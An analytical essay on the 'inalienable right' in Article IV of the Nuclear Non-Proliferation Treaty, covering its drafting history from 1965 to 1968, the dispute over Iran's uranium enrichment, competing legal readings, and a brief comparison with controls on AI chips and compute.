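# Claimed rights to peaceful technology: from Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to artificial intelligence

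## What does the NPT's "inalienable right" say, and what comes with it?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, all but five of which have promised never to make or acquire such weapons. Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of every party to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Governments have argued ever since about how far that right extends, and Iran bases its defence of its uranium enrichment on it. China and some other states have recently begun to describe artificial intelligence (AI) in similar terms, and the nuclear clause is the obvious precedent.

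On 29 April 2026, Iran and the United States both spoke about Iran's nuclear programme in New York, at the conference held every five years to review the treaty. Arguing from Article IV, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Najafi (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*, objected that other states were using inspections to make countries give up their "inherent right to develop a full national nuclear fuel cycle". The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel and includes enrichment, which can produce material for reactors or bombs. The American assistant secretary of state, Yeaw (2026), in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, said that Iran had built up a stockpile with "no credible, conceivable civilian justification" and had flagrantly violated Article III, which covers inspections. He did not object to peaceful nuclear energy itself and promised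 American help with it. The conference closed on 22 May with no agreed document, and Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, list the dispute between Iran and the United States among the causes.

### The bargain and its inspectors

Journalists usually describe the NPT as a trade, which is a fair account of the politics, but the legal text is more lopsided. WSB-TV's *US and Iran clash over Tehran's nuclear program* (2026) says that five nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards giving up their arsenals, and everyone else renounced the bomb in return for a guarantee that they could develop nuclear energy. The treaty's wording on nuclear energy is weaker than a guarantee.

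The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China qualify, and no other state ever can. Article I bars these five from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving them, making them or seeking help to make them. Article VI requires every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

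Article III requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The agency both promotes and inspects peaceful nuclear energy. It began work in 1957, before the treaty existed, and CSSS JMCNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2019), a reference work for diplomats, lists its original tasks as helping states with peaceful nuclear energy, providing assurance that they were not diverting materials to other uses, and giving early warning if they were.

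In practice, a state reports its stocks of nuclear material and every significant movement of them. Inspectors then visit, weigh and sample the material, seal containers, leave cameras running, and compare their findings with the state's records. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field and carried out checks at more than 1,400 sites over the past year, according to Shorouk News' Arabic report *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*.

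The method works well for material that a state has declared, but much less well for detecting a hidden plant. It also fails when inspectors cannot get in. Najafi told the review conference that no report shows Iran diverting even one gram of its enriched uranium. Grossi told the Security Council that his agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, and that 440 kg of highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. Both statements can be true, because inspectors left Iran after the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025 and Iran has since kept them away from the bombed sites. The lack of a finding is therefore weak evidence that no diversion occurred.

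### Article IV, phrase by phrase

Article IV has two paragraphs of quite different kinds. Paragraph 1 begins "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" that every party has to research, produce and use nuclear energy peacefully. Lawyers call an opening like this a savings clause, meaning that the treaty leaves an existing entitlement unchanged. The drafters used nearly the same formula in Article VII, for the right of neighbouring states to set up zones free of nuclear weapons.

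It follows that the right must come from somewhere other than the NPT. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, traces it to the broader sovereign right of states to use natural resources for their own interests. Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for thirty years and writes from the suppliers' side, but this point helps Iran as much as Washington. Because the NPT did not grant the right, the right is older than the treaty, which is roughly what Najafi needs when he calls it "inherent", a word that Article IV does not contain. The savings clause only stops anyone from reading the NPT itself as taking the right away. It does not settle whether other law, such as a Security Council resolution or a supplier's export statute, may restrict what a state does with it.

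"Inalienable" ordinarily describes a right that its holder cannot sell or sign away. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, claims much more than that. In a speech reported in ANA's *Iran Reaffirms Nuclear Rights*, he called the right to enrich "inherent, non-negotiable, and legally binding" and denied that political considerations could put conditions on it. The National Review opinion piece *There Is No International-Law ‘Right’ to Enrich Uranium* instead treats the word as rhetoric, on the grounds that very few countries had nuclear power in 1970 and that no country needs it for its defence. Neither reading is fully convincing. The drafters presumably meant something by such a strong word, but they put a condition in the same sentence, so it cannot mean "unconditional".

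A state can keep a right while agreeing not to use it for a time. The American envoy Steve Witkoff says he offered Iran ten years without enrichment, with the United States paying for the fuel, and that Iran flatly refused. This is his own account, reported in Iran International's *US envoy says Iran began nuclear talks insisting on ‘inalienable right’*. Had Iran accepted, it would have kept the right but not used it for a decade.

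Article IV recognizes the right "without discrimination". The NPT treats states with and without nuclear weapons differently, but this phrase keeps that distinction out of peaceful uses. Under the preamble, too, the benefits of nuclear technology should go to all parties, whether or not they have nuclear weapons. This gives Iran one of its better arguments. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil are non-nuclear-weapon states that enrich uranium, so a demand that only Iran stop looks discriminatory. The usual reply is that the IAEA has found Iran, but none of those four, in breach of its safeguards agreement, and that treating different conduct differently is not discrimination. That reply has force against Iran, but it would not justify a rule barring all newcomers from enrichment, including those with clean records.

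Paragraph 1 of Article IV requires parties to exercise the right "in conformity with Articles I and II", so it does not protect a weapons programme, whatever the state calls it. The European Union reaffirmed the right and repeated the condition in the treaty's own terms in EEAS's *EU Statement* to the 2026 conference. Western governments have at times gone further. In November 2025 the United States, Britain, France and Germany reaffirmed Iran's right but called it "conditional", in a passage demanding full access for inspectors (Iran Watch, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2025). The treaty's drafters, however, left Article III, on safeguards, out of the condition. Whether a state that breaks its safeguards agreement loses the right depends a good deal on that omission. Goodman nonetheless interprets the right as including a duty to accept monitoring.

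Paragraph 1 does not mention enrichment either. *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, made on behalf of Russia, infers that the treaty limits neither the fuel cycle nor the level of enrichment. The National Review piece, however, infers that a right to produce nuclear energy does not include a right to process uranium.

Under paragraph 2, all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and each has a right to take part in it. Parties "in a position to do so" must also contribute to the further development of peaceful uses, with due consideration for the needs of developing regions. Goodman, who is otherwise sceptical of rights talk, agrees that these are real obligations but denies that they add up to a right of access to any particular technology. By his account, the negotiators left the wording vague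 deliberately, and the United States said at the time that the undertaking would not override its export controls, the rules by which a supplier state licenses or refuses sales of sensitive goods. Iran's ambassador in New York, Iravani (2025), claims much more: he told the General Assembly that the transfer of nuclear science and technology is itself "an inalienable right". The treaty uses "inalienable" for the right in paragraph 1, not for the exchange in paragraph 2.

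Article III, paragraph 3, requires inspectors to apply safeguards in a way that complies with Article IV and avoids "hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties". Najafi's complaint that safeguards have become discriminatory and "highly restrictive" is in effect a claim that this provision has been breached. Goodman answers that the provision governs how the IAEA inspects and does not protect a state from penalties when it breaks its safeguards agreement or when the agency cannot confirm that its programme is peaceful. The wording seems to support this reading, since it concerns how safeguards are implemented. Under the same paragraph, safeguards should also not obstruct the exchange of equipment "for the processing, use or production of nuclear material", so the drafters evidently expected non-nuclear-weapon states to own some equipment of that sort.

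### Liberty and claim-right

Legal theorists, following the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, distinguish two things that people ordinarily call a "right". A person has a liberty to do something when they have no duty to refrain from it, and a claim-right when another party owes them something, such as payment, supply or non-interference. Two travellers may both be at liberty to buy the last seat on a train, and the one who arrives late has no complaint against the other. Once the railway has sold the ticket, the buyer has a claim to the seat and the railway has a duty to provide it. A useful test for a claim-right is whether one can name who owes what.

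Paragraph 1 of Article IV reads like a liberty. It confirms that the NPT does not require non-nuclear-weapon states to abstain from peaceful nuclear work, without placing any duty on others. Goodman describes states that assert both a sovereign right to decide on their own fuel cycle and an obligation on other states to respect that decision. Such an obligation turns the liberty into a claim-right against interference, and "nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted" is a weak basis for it. A state with only a liberty still has other protections. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force, which the NPT's preamble recalls, does not depend on Article IV, so the clause does not determine whether the attacks on Iran's plants were lawful.

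Paragraph 2 is closer to a claim-right, because it obliges all parties to do something for a beneficiary, but it doesn't define exactly what they owe. Article V shows that the drafters could be specific when they wanted to. It covers the use of nuclear explosions for engineering, such as digging canals, an idea that states have since dropped. Under it, non-nuclear-weapon states "shall be able to obtain" the benefits through an international body, on a non-discriminatory basis, at the lowest possible price and with no charge for research. Article IV has no price, supplying body or list of goods. A supplier that declines to sell centrifuges to one buyer has therefore not clearly breached it, but one that refused all nuclear exchange with a party in good standing would find it much harder to argue that it was facilitating the fullest possible exchange.

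### Why enrichment is the hard case

The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons designers want about 90 per cent. To raise the share, operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in fast cylinders. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, and the gas at the centre, now slightly richer in uranium-235, passes to the next centrifuge in a long chain.

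Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. They first give each concentration x a "value", chosen so that a machine does the same amount of work whatever the concentration of the gas it receives:

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln( x / (1 − x) )

The work needed to turn F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste is then

Work = P·V(product) + W·V(waste) − F·V(feed)

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent uranium-235 from natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, leaving waste at 0.3 per cent. Balancing the uranium-235 gives F = (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg of feed, which leaves about 217 kg of waste. The work comes to 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or 193 separative work units. Repeating the calculation for intermediate enrichment levels, with the same waste level, shows how much of the work is already done at each stage.

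| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium still in process | Work done so far | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 units | 0% |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 19.1 kg | 137 units | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 units | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 units | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 units | 100% |

A different waste level changes these shares by a couple of percentage points but not the overall pattern. Nearly all the work goes into removing uranium-238, and by the time enrichment reaches 5 per cent, the plant has discarded 199 of the 217 kg it will discard in total. According to CSSS JMCNS's handbook, going from 0.7 to 1 per cent may take as much effort as going from 10 to 90. By the formula, the two steps take about 34 and 33 units.

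In *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, its analysis of the 2026 negotiations, the Arms Control Association judged that Iran could technically build a bomb from its 60 per cent uranium but would far more likely enrich it to 90 per cent first. Feeding in 1.75 kg at 60 per cent and leaving the waste at 20 per cent would produce a kilogram at 90 per cent with a little over 2 units of enrichment work, instead of the full 5. If the 440 kg that Grossi cannot account for is at 60 per cent, it holds 264 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA treats 25 kg in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one weapon. Analysts call the time a state would need to get from permitted activity to the forbidden result its breakout time, and even a fully legal stock of reactor fuel shortens it a great deal.

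### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer trains such a model by passing vast amounts of text, images and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and changing them in small steps to improve the network's output. The finished model is a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it, copy it or train it further. They could use it to tutor schoolchildren or to look for weaknesses in another country's power grid.

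Training and running a model take computing power, or compute, which comes from advanced chips that few firms can design and fewer can manufacture. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second for a hundred days, would perform at most about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Chips are the part of AI most like centrifuges, since they are scarce physical goods that a supplier state can license or refuse. FLOP totals are much less like enrichment levels. The percentage of uranium-235 in a sample bears directly on whether it can explode, whereas a FLOP total is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better training methods keep lowering the total needed for a given ability.

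## How did the clause get into the treaty between 1965 and 1968?

Neither of the first two drafts of the NPT had an article on peaceful nuclear energy. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out most of the text between themselves, then took it to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, which they chaired jointly and where other members could comment and propose changes. Mohamed Shaker, a member of the Egyptian delegation there from 1965 to 1968, credits Article IV to the efforts of the non-nuclear-weapon states in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980). As a delegate of one of those states, he had some stake in that account, but American documents released since then largely support it.

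### The 1965 drafts and the Assembly's instructions

The American draft of 17 August 1965, which Shaker reprints in full, mentions peaceful nuclear activities once, in a provision requiring every party to cooperate in "facilitating" international safeguards on them. The final treaty, completed less than three years later, instead commits the parties to facilitate peaceful nuclear exchange. The Soviet draft of 24 September 1965 does not mention peaceful use in its preamble or its articles.

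On 19 November 1965 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 2028 (XX), which set out five principles for the treaty. It should have no loopholes, strike "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, be a step towards disarmament, contain workable provisions to make it effective, and leave groups of states free to ban nuclear weapons from their own regions. None of the five mentions nuclear energy. But a treaty that let five states keep their weapons and denied them to everyone else was hard to call balanced, and the non-nuclear-weapon states came to regard free use of nuclear energy as the most tangible thing they could get in return.

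This became a live dispute in August 1966, when the United States raised the question of peaceful nuclear explosions, the engineering blasts that Article V later covered. Only the nuclear powers would be allowed to carry them out, and other delegations feared that further fields would be reserved for the same few states. They also worried that inspectors would spy on their industries and that their countries would depend on the nuclear powers for fuel and equipment. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told parliament in April 1967 that the country would accept nothing that hindered peaceful use.

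### A model from Latin America

The idea for the clause came from the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. Governments in the region negotiated it between March 1965 and January 1967 and opened it for signature in February 1967. According to the Wilson Center's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968*, Mexican diplomats used the treaty and the Latin American countries behind it to increase their leverage in the NPT talks.

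Article 17 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco says that nothing in the treaty shall prejudice the rights of its parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in particular for their economic development and social progress. Like Article IV, it is a savings clause, but it does not use the word "inalienable". Its condition is wider than Article IV's because the parties must comply with the whole treaty, including its inspection provisions.

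Tlatelolco was also stricter about how states could use their nuclear material. According to an American document in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume E–2*, Tlatelolco requires parties to use all of it exclusively for peaceful purposes, whereas the NPT does not prohibit non-explosive military uses. Reactors for warships are the usual example.

On 21 March 1967 Mexico's delegate in Geneva proposed ideas for an NPT article on peaceful uses. The American delegate later conceded that the idea for Article IV had come from Tlatelolco.

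### Four texts

For American officials, the issue was mostly how to win signatures. In April 1967 Henry Owen, the State Department's head of policy planning, wrote of the non-nuclear states' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status" and suggested, among other things, assurances about the availability of peaceful nuclear technology. Burr (2018) collects this and other declassified records in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, compiled for the National Security Archive, a research institute. They show that American officials wanted to hold back an article on peaceful uses as a fallback, but Soviet negotiators persuaded them to include it immediately. The two governments then submitted identical drafts with the first version of Article IV on 24 August 1967.

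| Text | What Article IV contained | Who had asked |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August 1967, identical drafts | One paragraph, with the inalienable right and a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of information | Many non-nuclear-weapon states, with Tlatelolco as the model |
| 18 January 1968, identical drafts | Two paragraphs. The exchange now covers "scientific and technological information", and parties able to do so must co-operate in developing peaceful uses further | Mexico |
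| 11 March 1968, joint draft | No change | Brazil, Italy and Nigeria had proposed changes without success |
| 31 May 1968, revised draft | All parties "undertake to facilitate" the exchange, which now includes equipment and materials, and the needs of developing areas receive due consideration | Nigeria, Italy and Chile |

The wording of the right never changed after August 1967. This helps explain why the treaty requires the right to be exercised in conformity with Articles I and II but not Article III. When the two powers wrote that condition, they had not agreed on safeguards, and Article III was missing from their drafts. Article III was in place by January 1968, but they revised Article IV that month and again in May without adding it to the condition. The records do not show whether they saw no need to or did not want to reopen a sentence that everyone had accepted.

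The link they did make runs the other way. A declassified internal history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which handled the talks for Washington, shows that in late August 1967 American negotiators criticised the Soviet text on safeguards, partly because it did not protect economic and technological development or the international exchange of nuclear materials and equipment (State Department, 2018). On 1 September the Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, offered a compromise under which inspectors would have to comply with Article IV and avoid hampering that development. Washington counted this as a gain for its European allies, who had their own inspection system and large civil programmes. The United States had thus wanted the protection in Article III, paragraph 3, that Iran now cites.

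Roshchin's text also set terms for exports. A party could supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with equipment "especially designed or prepared for the processing, use or production of special fissionable material", provided that safeguards applied to the material. Special fissionable material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The text left each supplier free to decide whether to sell.

### Mexico's "duty"

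Jorge Castañeda, Mexico's ambassador in Geneva, formally presented four amendments on 19 September 1967, covering peaceful uses, peaceful explosions, disarmament and nuclear-free zones. He called the August draft satisfactory on the whole but said it did not strike the balance the General Assembly had asked for. On peaceful uses, he wanted the inalienable right and the exchange of information in separate paragraphs. He also wanted the treaty to state a "duty" of the nuclear-weapon states to promote peaceful uses, especially in the territories of states without nuclear weapons.

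The Americans welcomed the first request but were alarmed by the second. Their delegation told Washington that a "duty" to share technology was unacceptable, but that many non-aligned countries would treat the response to Mexico as a test of whether the two powers meant to force a finished treaty on them. On 2 October Roshchin and his American counterpart, Adrian Fisher, agreed to reject the word "duty", but Roshchin still thought it very desirable to meet Mexico's wishes in some other way.

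Fisher showed Castañeda the new wording over lunch on 24 October. Castañeda asked for something closer to his original, under which parties in a position to do so "shall contribute". Fisher insisted on "cooperate", and Castañeda did not object. The January text used both verbs, so that parties able to do so "shall also co-operate in contributing" to the further development of peaceful uses. The word "shall" makes this an obligation, but a state that has to cooperate, rather than simply contribute, can justify giving nothing by saying that the parties have not yet agreed on a project.

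India and Brazil told the other non-aligned members that Mexico's proposals "did not go far enough", according to a Mexican delegate who described the meeting to the Americans.

### Nigeria, Italy and Chile

Nigeria objected to the phrase "right to participate". Its delegate argued that a right to take part in an exchange means little if nobody has to exchange anything, and proposed replacing the phrase with an undertaking to facilitate. In March 1968 the American delegation saw no need for the change, arguing that the second half of the paragraph already contained an obligation and that such an obligation had to be general. The joint draft of 11 March left Article IV as it was.

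Italy wanted a guaranteed supply of nuclear fuel. It had few energy resources of its own, remembered how hard it had been to get German coal during the Second World War, and was building power reactors. Most of them used American designs that ran on enriched uranium, and the United States dominated the supply. In February 1968 Italy proposed a separate paragraph in Article IV on the supply of nuclear materials and the equipment to use them for peaceful purposes. Its delegate said that non-nuclear-weapon states had to be able to count on access to these materials at all times. India, Pakistan and Tanzania were among Italy's supporters.

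The two powers gave way only when the draft reached the General Assembly, where they needed votes. The Assembly debated the treaty from April to June 1968. *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* (1968), written for the Mexican government, states that the Latin American countries had drafted changes to the text and that the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted some of them. American diplomats had tried to prevent Mexico's late amendments but only partly succeeded, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*.

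The revised treaty of 31 May partly met the Nigerian and Italian requests. It added Nigeria's phrase "undertake to facilitate" but kept the right to participate, which Nigeria had wanted the phrase to replace. It added "equipment" and "materials" to the list of things to exchange, as Italy had asked, but not the separate paragraph on supply. It also added a reference to the needs of developing areas, after Chile had raised the position of less developed countries.

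Italy and its supporters also gained wording in the resolution commending the treaty, which the Assembly passed on 12 June 1968. Its preamble states that, "pursuant to the provisions of the treaty", all signatories have the right to peaceful research, production and use, and "will be able to acquire source and special fissionable materials", as well as equipment for processing, using and producing nuclear material. This is firmer than anything in Article IV, and it covers enriched uranium. However, the preamble of a resolution binds nobody, and the phrase "pursuant to the provisions of the treaty" makes the wording subject to whatever limits the treaty contains. At most, it is good evidence of what the treaty's supporters told one another they were getting.

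### The proposals that failed

Romania wanted the treaty to grant the right "on a basis of equality" as well as "without discrimination". Canada's delegate replied that the two phrases meant the same, and Romania dropped the idea. Brazil tried twice, in October 1967 and February 1968, to extend the inalienable right to nuclear explosives for civil engineering. This proposal was rejected for its substance. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, told Japan's foreign minister that such devices were "no different from nuclear explosives used in weapons".

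Switzerland wanted a binding commitment to share the civilian by-products of weapons research, but the subject stayed in the preamble. American officials said there was little left to share, and Rusk called the industrial benefit "infinitesimal".

Spain's proposal came closest to naming the fuel cycle. In a memorandum of February 1968, Spain asked that the exchange of information expressly cover the entire technology of reactors and fuels, but the final text does not include this wording. In May 1968, Mexico suggested that the article give a right of access as well as a right to participate, but the final text does not include a right of access.

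Mexico had also sought firm terms of supply for peaceful nuclear explosions. Its September 1967 amendment, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *The Mexican Amendments*, provided that suppliers should not withhold assistance "because of extraneous considerations". A phrase like that in Article IV would have given Iran a strong case against export controls, but Mexico proposed it only for explosions, and the final treaty omitted it.

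Italy made its most ambitious proposal on 1 August 1967, before the first draft of Article IV appeared. Its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, suggested that the nuclear-weapon states commit to transferring agreed amounts of fissionable material to the other states, combined with a UN fund for practical nuclear projects. Delegates praised the plan, but the committee never examined it seriously. Shaker attributes this to the pressure of drafting in late 1967 and early 1968.

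The record supports reading the failure of Mexico's "duty" as a decision to keep it out of the treaty, since Fisher and Roshchin both refused the word because of what it meant. There is much weaker evidence of such a decision about the Italian paragraph. The American delegation at first told Italy that the paragraph was unnecessary, because the undertaking to cooperate already included the supply of nuclear materials. A state that withdraws a proposal after hearing that the text already covers it has not conceded the point. It has some reason to rely on the assurance, though saying that cooperation "would include supply" falls well short of accepting an obligation to supply.

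### What Washington told its allies and its Senate

The United States told its allies, in a written answer to one of their questions, that "the treaty deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted". The question concerned NATO's nuclear arrangements, not reactors or fuel, but the principle is general. An American delegate in Geneva accepted that the treaty therefore permitted whatever it did not specifically prohibit.

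American officials applied the same reasoning to the most sensitive civil technologies. According to Burr, the government's public position was that activities close to a weapons capability, such as separating plutonium from spent fuel, were compatible with peaceful use as long as they were under safeguards. In July 1968 William Foster, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that neither uranium enrichment nor stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme would violate Article II, so long as safeguards covered it. This is the clearest statement on the subject that any of the treaty's drafters made at the time, but it is only one government's view of what the treaty forbids. Foster did not say that Article IV gave anyone a right to enrich, and he had reason to describe the treaty carefully because he was seeking the Senate's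 consent to it.

Some American officials had noticed the problem of breakout time before the treaty was in force. They warned that a state could legally reach what they called "nuclear pregnancy" inside the treaty and then withdraw, according to the National Security Archive.

The United States told different audiences different things about supplying nuclear technology. When its delegate introduced the final wording of Article IV at the United Nations, he called the sharing of this technology a right of the non-nuclear powers and "a commitment to action" by the nuclear powers and everyone else able to contribute. Some delegations concluded that they would not have to give anything in exchange. Canada and Australia expected cooperative projects with shared responsibilities, not unlimited gifts.

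Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, was more guarded before the Senate Armed Services Committee. He said that parties would have to cooperate "only to the extent that they are in a position to do so", and that what they received in return might well influence what they gave. The two accounts are compatible, but a delegate who had heard only the first would have expected more cooperation than Seaborg described.

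American practice was closer to Seaborg's version. The government publicly defended safeguarded fuel-cycle work while working with European allies to keep gas centrifuge technology secret and control its export. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, so West Germany and the Netherlands, both non-nuclear-weapon states, were moving into enrichment just as the treaty took effect. Washington did not consider this a breach of Article II, or its own secrecy a breach of Article IV.

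### How much the negotiators settled

Accounts differ on how much Article IV mattered at the time. Shaker writes that this article and Article V drew most of the comments on the treaty in Geneva after 1967. According to the editorial notes to *Selected key documents from UK state papers*, a collection mostly of Foreign Office documents, the negotiators gave it little attention compared with nuclear sharing in NATO and safeguards. The administrative history of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in a copy held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), has about one page on peaceful uses. The accounts probably differ because they reflect different sides of the negotiations. Delegates from countries without the bomb spent their speeches on Article IV, while officials in London and Washington regarded it as an acceptable concession and concentrated on other issues. The files of the two powers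 that wrote the treaty are therefore a poor source for a considered view of how far the right extends.

Nobody seriously contested that all parties were free to use nuclear energy peacefully. Shaker reports unanimity that the treaty should not hamper access to the technology, and he thought that it ruled out no area of peaceful work. But no draft defined "peaceful" or listed the activities that the right covers. At a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states in Geneva in September 1968, West Germany's delegate complained that the treaty did not distinguish clearly enough between peaceful uses and prohibited weapons work. The present dispute over whether the right includes enrichment starts from this lack of a clear definition.

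The same conference showed that the states most interested in enrichment thought they had secured little. Ireland's delegate said that Article IV gave no absolute guarantee that the benefits would reach all states fairly. Spain's delegate argued that it was contrary to the spirit of the article for the nuclear powers to keep their methods of making slightly enriched uranium to themselves, though he did not claim that it breached the text. Switzerland drafted a resolution calling for effective access to advanced nuclear technology, including the secret techniques of uranium enrichment, but settled for a milder version, which it sponsored with Japan and several European countries. This invited the nuclear-weapon states to tell the IAEA regularly whether they might be able to declassify information once national security no longer required secrecy.

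## Does the right include uranium enrichment?

The states that wanted centrifuge technology in 1968 were asking its owners to share it. Whether a non-nuclear-weapon state may build its own enrichment plant is a separate question. Article IV does not directly settle it, because the article does not mention enrichment or any other step in making fuel. Governments and lawyers have answered the question in three ways.

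### Three readings

In a working paper for the NPT's members, *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy* (2024), Iran applies the right to "all areas of nuclear activities and technology for peaceful purposes", including enrichment and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. It says the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, has repeatedly affirmed a right to a full national fuel cycle. The group's recent wording is more careful than Iran's. According to Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right’*, the group asserts each state's sovereign right to set its fuel-cycle policies in accordance with "its rights and obligations under the Treaty", so states can still dispute what those obligations are.

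The legal case for Iran's reading rests on the text of Article IV, which refers to nuclear energy in general terms and excludes only work that conflicts with the ban on weapons. If the drafters had wanted to exclude fuel-making as well, they could have said so. The practical case is that a right to run reactors is of little use if a foreign supplier can cut off the fuel, a risk that had worried Italy.

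Goodman calls the treaty "silent" on the fuel cycle. He says it "generally permits" enrichment and reprocessing by states that do not use them to make weapons, but establishes no right to any particular technology. On this reading, whether a given plant is lawful depends on Articles I, II and III, and Article IV adds little. Ford (2005), in *NPT Article IV*, also said that the treaty was silent on whether compliant states had a right to the full fuel cycle, speaking for the United States at that year's review conference.

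The narrowest reading comes from American analysts around Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. In Sokolski's collection *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2010), Robert Zarate argues that the right covers fuel-making only if it is economically beneficial, it carries a low risk of proliferation, and the IAEA can safeguard it effectively. He derives the first condition from the preamble, which promises all parties the benefits of nuclear technology, not the technology itself, and he reads the phrase "without discrimination" as referring to that promise. He derives the low-risk condition from Articles I and II and the safeguards condition from Article III.

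Zarate draws on Article V, under which non-nuclear-weapon states could not have nuclear explosives for digging canals but could ask a nuclear power to do the blasting. He suggests that enriched uranium could work the same way, with suppliers selling the fuel and keeping the centrifuges. In the same collection, Sokolski and George Perkovich cite a rule of contract law that when a text has two possible meanings, a judge should prefer the one that serves its main purpose. They argue that a non-proliferation treaty that let every member come within days of a bomb would be a legal cover for proliferation.

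### Wording and purpose

International lawyers interpret treaties by the rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They also take account of later agreements among the parties about the treaty's meaning, and of later practice that shows such agreement. Last, they may consult the drafting record to confirm the meaning or to settle it if it is still unclear.

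Ford has since argued on his website, New Paradigms Forum, that Article IV protects "nuclear energy" itself and not every technology connected with it. But Article IV does not name reactors or fuel factories either, so his argument would exclude them too. Article III also weighs against his reading, because it puts safeguards on fissionable material in all the peaceful activities of non-nuclear-weapon states, whether they are producing, processing or using it. The drafters therefore expected peaceful programmes to produce such material. However, "producing" need not refer to enrichment, because any uranium reactor makes some plutonium.

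Zarate's economic condition has the least support in the treaty's text. The preamble mentions benefits, but no article requires a nuclear programme to make money, and a government may reasonably pay extra for fuel that nobody can withhold. In his chapter in Sokolski's collection, Ford wants the international community to develop a standard for weighing nuclear technology's real economic benefit against non-nuclear alternatives. If that standard doesn't exist yet, states can hardly have agreed to it in 1968.

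The comparison with Article V also fails in an important respect. Articles I and II ban "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, so the drafters knew how to forbid a civil technology that was too close to a weapon, yet they did not forbid centrifuges.

Zarate's side has a stronger case on the treaty's purpose. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, whom Zarate quotes, called the NPT "a treaty against proliferation, not for nuclear development". The legal scholar Daniel Joyner instead concludes from the treaty's diplomatic history that peaceful use, non-proliferation and disarmament are equal pillars. A reviewer of his work for the Arms Control Association reports widespread but not universal agreement that the three deserve equal treatment. Even if non-proliferation comes first, the treaty's purpose only helps a reader choose between possible meanings of its words, and does not add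 a prohibition that the drafters left out. Ford prefers a reading close to Zarate's but concedes that the text does not rule out a broad right of access to technology and that both views may be "legally available".

The evidence about inspections is better than the legal argument that Zarate builds on it. Sokolski and Perkovich cite a British reprocessing plant that could not account for nearly 30 kg of plutonium and a Japanese one that lost track of 206 kg over about fifteen years. The IAEA found both gaps within permissible limits. The figures include measurement error. Much of the material in a plutonium plant is in solution or stuck in pipes, whereas a centrifuge plant can weigh its uranium in cylinders.

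The trouble with enrichment is how quickly a plant could produce bomb material. According to the same collection, the Australian safeguards official John Carlson put the shortest time a small commercial plant would need to turn reactor-grade uranium into bomb material at between 18 hours and 12 days. Even if inspectors noticed at once, governments could have too little time to respond. That is a serious reason not to want more such plants, but it also applies to the ones in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and few governments would say that those have been outside the NPT's protection all along.

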